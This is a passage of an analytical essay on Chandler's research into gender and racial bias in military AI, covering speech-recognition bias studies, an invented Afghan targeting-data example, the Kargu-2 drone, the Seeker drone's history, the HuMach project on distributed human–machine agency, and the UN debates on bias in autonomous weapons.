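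*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tested nine speech models on two collections of recordings. One of its authors works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The gender gap was negligible in one collection. In the other, where everyone read from the same set of sentences, all nine models made more errors with men than with women. They also made the most errors with Black speakers, whatever the model's design. Chandler warns of a voice-control system that fails to recognise a female pilot. These results give more reason to worry about a Black pilot than a female one, and they support her wider claim that errors fall unevenly on different groups.

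Other writers repeated the 70 per cent figure and stated some of the report's warnings more strongly. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Women, Peace and Security*, a guest post for Our Secure Future, presents the figure as fact. It also says that autonomous weapons "frequently" mistake civilian men for combatants, whereas Chandler wrote only that they may.

### Afghanistan, with invented numbers

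Chandler describes an exercise in which military cadets trained small robotic tanks, armed with spears, to attack balloons. Red balloons represented enemy fighters and other colours represented civilians. Some cadets taught their tanks to turn away from civilians, while others let them burst balloons freely. The cadets' choices clearly affected what the tanks did, but in an insurgency no colour distinguishes fighters from civilians.

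She then considers what would happen if engineers trained a model on data from the war in Afghanistan, where armed forces judged who was an acceptable target partly by age and gender. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the data include 200 men of military age, all labelled as combatants, though only 10 were fighters. A model that learns to call every such man a combatant will match the labels perfectly, so its developers can report 100 per cent accuracy even though it wrongly flags 190 civilians.

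Testing the model on records held back from training would not reveal the mistake if the same rule had been used to label them. Removing gender from the data might not help, because clothing and head coverings can still indicate it. Chandler recommends testing with scenarios that differ from the training data, but this works only if someone has independently established who was a fighter. The 2002 Predator strike raised the same problem. If the data also labeled every woman a civilian, the model would miss any woman who fought.

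Chandler presents this as a danger and doesn't show that any armed force has trained a targeting model this way. The example still shows buyers of such systems why a high accuracy score means little until they know where the labels came from.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The report's one battlefield case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes close to its target. A UN panel of experts described fighting in Libya on 27 March 2020 between forces of the UN-recognised government and their opponents. Chandler writes cautiously that drones "potentially" hunted down supply convoys and retreating opposition forces. The Kargu-2 can work by remote control or autonomously. It was unclear whether anyone was operating it, and there was no public information about its machine-learning model.

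Chandler found no indication that use of the weapon had broken the rules of engagement, but she was concerned that its users could exploit the uncertainty to deflect criticism. The manufacturer's promotional video shows the drone exploding in front of a square target, which is much easier to recognise than a combatant in battle. The case supports her demand for disclosure, since outsiders can't check a weapon for bias if they don't know whether it was choosing its own targets, but it offers no evidence about gender bias itself.

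### What the report asks for

Chandler wants military AI to follow the policies on women, peace and security that armed forces have adopted under Security Council resolution 1325, passed in 2000. This means reviewing how each system treats women, men, girls and boys, and whether its designers considered conflict prevention. The review should cover recruiting and logistics as well as weapons.

Chandler recommends that developers document each data set, including why and how they collected it and what it is suitable for. They would test each model by gender, age and race, and by combinations of these, because average results can hide failures for particular groups. In one of her examples, a smile detector often detected smiles on older men who were not smiling, and its developers found the problem only by breaking down the results. Independent auditors would check the system, and the review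 team would include gender experts and take comments from users. For some systems that identify people, she proposes an international committee to check whether one culture's norms are being treated as universal. She also wants moratoriums or bans on systems that could continue or worsen gender-based harm, because voluntary ethics guidelines can reassure investors and the public without changing much.

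Testing by group is practical, at least for faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* includes a table of error rates by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025. But newer research suggests that military auditors would need to look at more than the gap between groups. Öztürk and colleagues found that some poor models looked fair because their error rates were similarly high for every group. Ginjala and colleagues found that a model's error rates could be fairly even across accents in clean recordings but much less even in noisy ones. In their fairest model, the worst-served accent group had 1.8 times the error rate of the best-served group in clean recordings and almost three times in noisy ones, so an audit done in quiet conditions would reveal very little about how well a model would work for a helicopter crew.

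The report doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. It also doesn't explain why a government would let an international committee examine a secret targeting model, which is probably the biggest practical obstacle to its proposals.

### Correct the bias or ban the weapon?

A weapon that recognises people more fairly may simply be better at finding them. Chandler notes that the people whom a military system must represent adequately "are also targets who can be killed", and that for many people inclusion in such systems will mean surveillance and control. But poor recognition doesn't reliably protect people either, because a weapon cannot avoid a civilian it has failed to detect. In The Global Observatory, Chandler imagines a woman of colour near a military fortification whom an AI system does not recognise as human.

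If states banned the use of autonomous weapons against people, nobody would have to decide how accurate a model must be before it may kill. In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban this use, ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and regulate the rest. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a prohibition on systems that use sensors to target people and on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Under such a ban, states would also give up any autonomous weapon that turned out to distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do.

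People who think AI can protect civilians believe that would give up too much. Chandler cites the military ethicists Jai Galliott and Jason Scholtz for the idea that AI could record the time and place of every shot, making it easier to hold forces accountable. The invented Afghan example also supports their case, since a model with correct labels and enough information would flag 10 men instead of 200. But those labels may be hard to supply, because whether someone is a fighter depends on what they do, which a camera may not see, and fighters can change their appearance. Chandler expects armed forces to disguise soldiers as people a model would classify as civilians, perhaps by using gender, which would put real civilians under greater suspicion.

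A system that could only call off an attack would avoid part of the objection, because better recognition of civilians would save lives without selecting targets. But an army could use the same software to search for everyone it does not classify as a civilian.

Chandler endorses the ICRC's limits on autonomous weapons but argues that they are not enough. They would not cover the AI that armed forces use for logistics, cyber operations, intelligence and recruitment. Some of these uses can still lead to deaths, for example through a mistake in intelligence analysis, even though the software does not fire a weapon.

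This is convincing for a recruiting program, because making it fairer to women doesn't help anyone aim a weapon, but less convincing for software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer. A ban on autonomous weapons could leave such software legal, and a successful audit could make it better at finding people. Chandler's proposed moratoriums could stop its use, but governments would have to impose them on their own armed forces.

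## From bias to shared agency, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Chandler published "Apartheid drone", a history of the South African Seeker drone, in *Social Studies of Science*. IsisCB's *Drones (aircraft)* lists its subtitle as "Infrastructures of militarism and the hidden genealogies of the South African Seeker". The word "genealogies" connects the article to the method of *Unmanning*.

### The Seeker

The Seeker was an unarmed surveillance drone. According to FlightCom's *A History of South African UAVs*, the South African Air Force, then serving a white minority government, flew it in Angola from 1987 to watch enemy troops and direct artillery. Each flight had a crew of four. One pilot handled take-off and landing from the edge of the runway, and a second flew the rest of the mission from a truck, alongside a commander and a camera operator. Fahrney's crews had divided the flying in much the same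 way fifty years earlier.

Accounts of the Seeker's origins differ. FlightCom presents it as the successor to the Champion, a small drone that a South African research council and the manufacturer Kentron first flew in 1977. Military Periscope, a defence database, says it was developed from Israel's Scout with Israeli help. Both could be right, because South Africa's air force bought Scouts from 1980 onwards. The UN Security Council had imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, which gave both governments a reason to keep quiet about Israel's involvement.

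FlightCom also reports that the air force was delighted with its Scouts because missiles brought down only three of them, "at no cost in human life". That phrase covers only South African aircrew. It leaves out the people shelled by the artillery that the drones were finding targets for. Chandler's term "unmanning" fits the phrase well.

*Unmanning* had already extended the history of drones to Israel and Lebanon. According to Society and Space, Chandler argues in the book that the US military later presented tactics from a 1986 CIA report on the Lebanon war as legitimate targeted killing rather than terrorism. The Seeker extends this history to South Africa, which received Israeli designs in the 1980s, as the United States did, and later sold an improved Seeker to Algeria and the United Arab Emirates. In this history the United States is one customer among several. Shared aircraft don't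 prove shared ideas about whom to watch or kill, however, and a historian would need orders, training manuals or the crews' memories to show that.

### Everyday militarism

In her February 2022 interview with The Good Robot, Chandler linked home television to military drones. The US Navy had paid the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to develop television for its assault drones, and Chandler said that after the Navy cancelled the drones, this work laid the foundation for the television sets of the 1950s. She was careful not to credit the military with all the inventions of the century, but she overstates its role in this one. The BBC was broadcasting to homes in 1936 and RCA was selling sets by 1939, so the wartime contracts may have improved domestic television but didn't make it possible.

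Chandler thinks AI is moving in the opposite direction, from companies to armed forces. That makes PowerPoint slides, data centres and email, which Georgetown University lists among her subjects, reasonable places to look for militarism. Someone who would refuse to work on a weapon may never think about the slides officials use to propose one.

Chandler put the proposed American budget for military AI that year at $5 billion and predicted that such spending would produce AI "designed for war". She said universities should question the money they accept. Her own example of television counts against the prediction, because the Navy funded the technology for a guided bomb and it was later used to broadcast quiz shows. Military funding probably influences which problems engineers solve first more than what people eventually do with the results.

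Chandler's alternative was an "anti-target", software that would identify people who should not be attacked. She proposed it on the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The Danish project

As part of her current work on AI, Chandler participates in HuMach, a project on human–machine interaction in military AI led by Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark. *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode* (Jørgensen, 2023) reports a grant of 5.8 million Danish kroner from the Independent Research Fund Denmark. UNIDIR calls HuMach a three-year project, but the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) lists it as running for four years, from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028.

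Bode's centre lists Chandler as one of four collaborators outside its core team in Denmark. She takes part "in her personal capacity", not on behalf of Georgetown. The others work at Northeastern University, the British military academy at Sandhurst and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The project's central idea is distributed agency. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, defines agency as the capacity to decide and act. Agency is distributed when a decision arises from the interaction of people and machines, so that examining either alone cannot explain it.

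Suppose an air force is choosing what to strike in a town of 400 buildings. Software combines drone video, phone locations and old intelligence reports, then shows an analyst five buildings, each with a score. The analyst has two minutes to review them, and rejects one and sends the other four to a commander.

The analyst made a real decision and could have rejected all five. But the software had removed 395 buildings from view before the analyst started. The scores suggested how much doubt was reasonable, and the deadline left no time to watch the video again. The software had learned to identify suspicious buildings from earlier analysts' labels.

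Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum. An analyst with an hour, the original video and permission to add unscored buildings would have more room for judgement than one with ten seconds, who would have almost none. Researchers at AutoNorms, Bode's earlier project, make a similar point in *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, sent to the UN in 2025. They warn that software that recommends actions narrows the options people consider, and that people tend to trust such software too much, especially under pressure.

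American and British military planners usually describe the relationship between people and machines as a division of labour in which each does what it is best at. Bode objects that this division creates new weaknesses. For example, people are bad at staying alert when their main job is to watch a machine that is usually right.

She suggests that armed forces might accept more machine agency in processing data than in nominating targets. The invented case shows that the two would be hard to separate, because cutting 400 buildings to five looks like data processing but largely determines what the air force will attack.

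### Does anyone remain responsible?

Many states and campaigners defend a different standard, "meaningful human control", under which people must keep real power over the use of force. Early discussions focused on the last step before a weapon fires. An operator "in the loop" must approve an attack, while one "on the loop" can only veto it. The analyst and commander in the invented case are both in the loop, so they would satisfy a simple version of the standard. Bode thinks this arrangement can give the appearance of control without much substance. The crews of some air defence systems have only seconds to approve a launch.

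Anna Nadibaidze, a HuMach researcher, raised a related objection in a 2025 Lund University talk, *Conceptualizing the Human Role in Warfare*. She said the standard oversimplifies how working with a machine changes the person meant to control it.

Defenders of human control can fairly reply that, as Bode acknowledges, newer versions of it cover the whole life of a system, from research and testing to retirement. Control is also easier to write into a treaty than "distributed agency", which describes how a decision came about but doesn't forbid anything. A lawyer can ask whether a commander had the time, information and authority to stop an attack, and a state can promise to provide all three.

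Spreading agency risks spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody can be blamed. If one of the four strikes kills a family, the analyst can point to the score, the engineer to the analyst, and the commander to both. Bode takes this risk seriously. International law depends on people being answerable for their actions, and lawyers have worried for two decades about "responsibility gaps" that learning machines might create. The AutoNorms researchers add that people in such arrangements may feel less morally responsible for killing.

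Bode replies that recognising distributed agency doesn't mean giving up on human judgement. She wants armed forces to map where people are losing room to decide, determine which cases are unacceptable, and write rules accordingly. She also points out that pretending humans have full control can lead to the wrong person being blamed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

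This is a convincing argument against blaming only the analyst. It doesn't fully explain who should answer instead, because Bode's proposals concern what armed forces do before an attack, and she leaves prosecution as an open problem. Still, people don't become less responsible because others share the responsibility. A court can hold two people fully liable for the same death. A good map of the invented case would record who set the two-minute limit and who decided that five buildings were enough, and investigators could start with those people.

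Bode wrote the policy brief alone, and Chandler's statements have a different emphasis. In 2022, before HuMach began, Chandler said that drones and AI are agents only through their connection to people. Bode writes of the "substantive agency" of AI technologies, though she too rejects the idea that machines have agency separate from the people who design and train them. The difference is small but has practical consequences. An investigator who followed Chandler's wording would look to the people behind the system, and one who followed Bode's would keep in mind that those people may have had less choice than the records suggest. Chandler also allowed for this, saying that engineers often feel they have little control over what they build.

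### Human difference in the law of war

Chandler is extending her 2021 report as a Fellow in UNIDIR's Integrated Approaches programme. She asks how the design of military systems interacts with international law and norms on the use of force, and is looking for unstated ideas about human difference in these rules.

The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters, but someone has to decide what a fighter looks like. When armed forces judge this partly by age and sex, as they did in Afghanistan, correcting errors in the data won't remove the assumption, because they regard it as a correct application of the rule.

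One could reply that the law is sound, since it protects civilians whatever their sex or age, and that the people who apply it are at fault. To answer, Chandler would need to show which assumptions come from the legal texts and which from military habit. States could change a habit through training and orders, but they would have to renegotiate a treaty to change its text.

### Bias returns to Geneva

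The expert group on autonomous weapons continued to discuss bias after Chandler's report. Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho trace the debate in a fact sheet for UNIDIR. Delegates considered gender bias in 2022 and 2023 in discussions of ethics, legal reviews and risk reduction, but the final documents of both years left it out. The group decides by consensus, so the omission doesn't show that most states had lost interest.

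On 8 March 2024, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay submitted a working paper on addressing bias in autonomous weapons. They pointed to growing evidence of gender and racial bias in AI and warned that systems trained on data reproduce existing inequalities. UNIDIR supported the effort with a side event.

Delegates still disagreed about whether bias is always unwanted. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) trace this disagreement to two meanings of the word, much like the two that Chandler had separated in 2021. A self-driving car trained on London streets is biased in the neutral sense, because it will drive better in London, and its makers may want that. States that raise the subject usually mean unfair treatment. Blanchard and Bruun propose that "bias in military AI" should mean skewed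 performance that makes a system behave "unjustifiably" differently according to characteristics such as race, gender or class. This definition is usable, but it leaves room to disagree about what justifies a difference, since an army that treats young men as likely fighters believes it has a justification.

Several researchers credit Chandler's 2021 report. Bode did so in a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which grew out of her presentation to the expert group. According to Biometric Update's *In a military context, bias in AI reflects the decisions of its makers*, Bode wrote that bias in military AI had received little detailed attention and named the report as the main exception. Blanchard and Bruun cite Chandler on the need to understand bias better and on data sets that over- or underrepresent some populations. Mohan and Cho also link to the report.

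This is good evidence that specialists use the report, but weaker evidence that it has influenced governments, since Bode now works with Chandler and the fact sheet comes from the institute that published her work. The fact sheet also omits Chandler's qualification that the review of 133 AI systems covered only biased ones.

By 2026 the discussion had become more legal. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) describes a meeting of 36 lawyers, officials, technologists and other experts in Geneva on 9 March. DCAF, a centre for security governance, organised the meeting with Canada's UN mission and the Canadian Red Cross. Speakers treated bias as a possible breach of the law of war. A system might mark a young man with a gun as a fighter when he is hunting or attending a ceremony, or miss civilians because it doesn't recognise a minority dialect. Chandler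 had warned of both kinds of error in 2021, but this doesn't show that the speakers took the idea from her.

Participants insisted on meaningful human control but worried about leaving the final user to catch every error. They wanted people to take responsibility for bias throughout a system's life, a view close to Bode's. They agreed that nobody can remove bias entirely, and some thought certain uses of AI could never comply with the law. DCAF adds that nobody has yet produced evidence that sufficient safeguards are possible.

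The meeting also heard about a use of Ukraine's Delta system that resembles Chandler's "anti-target". The system collects information on where civilians are moving and distinguishes adults from children, which helps aid workers send the right supplies. Ukrainian forces also use it to manage the battlefield.
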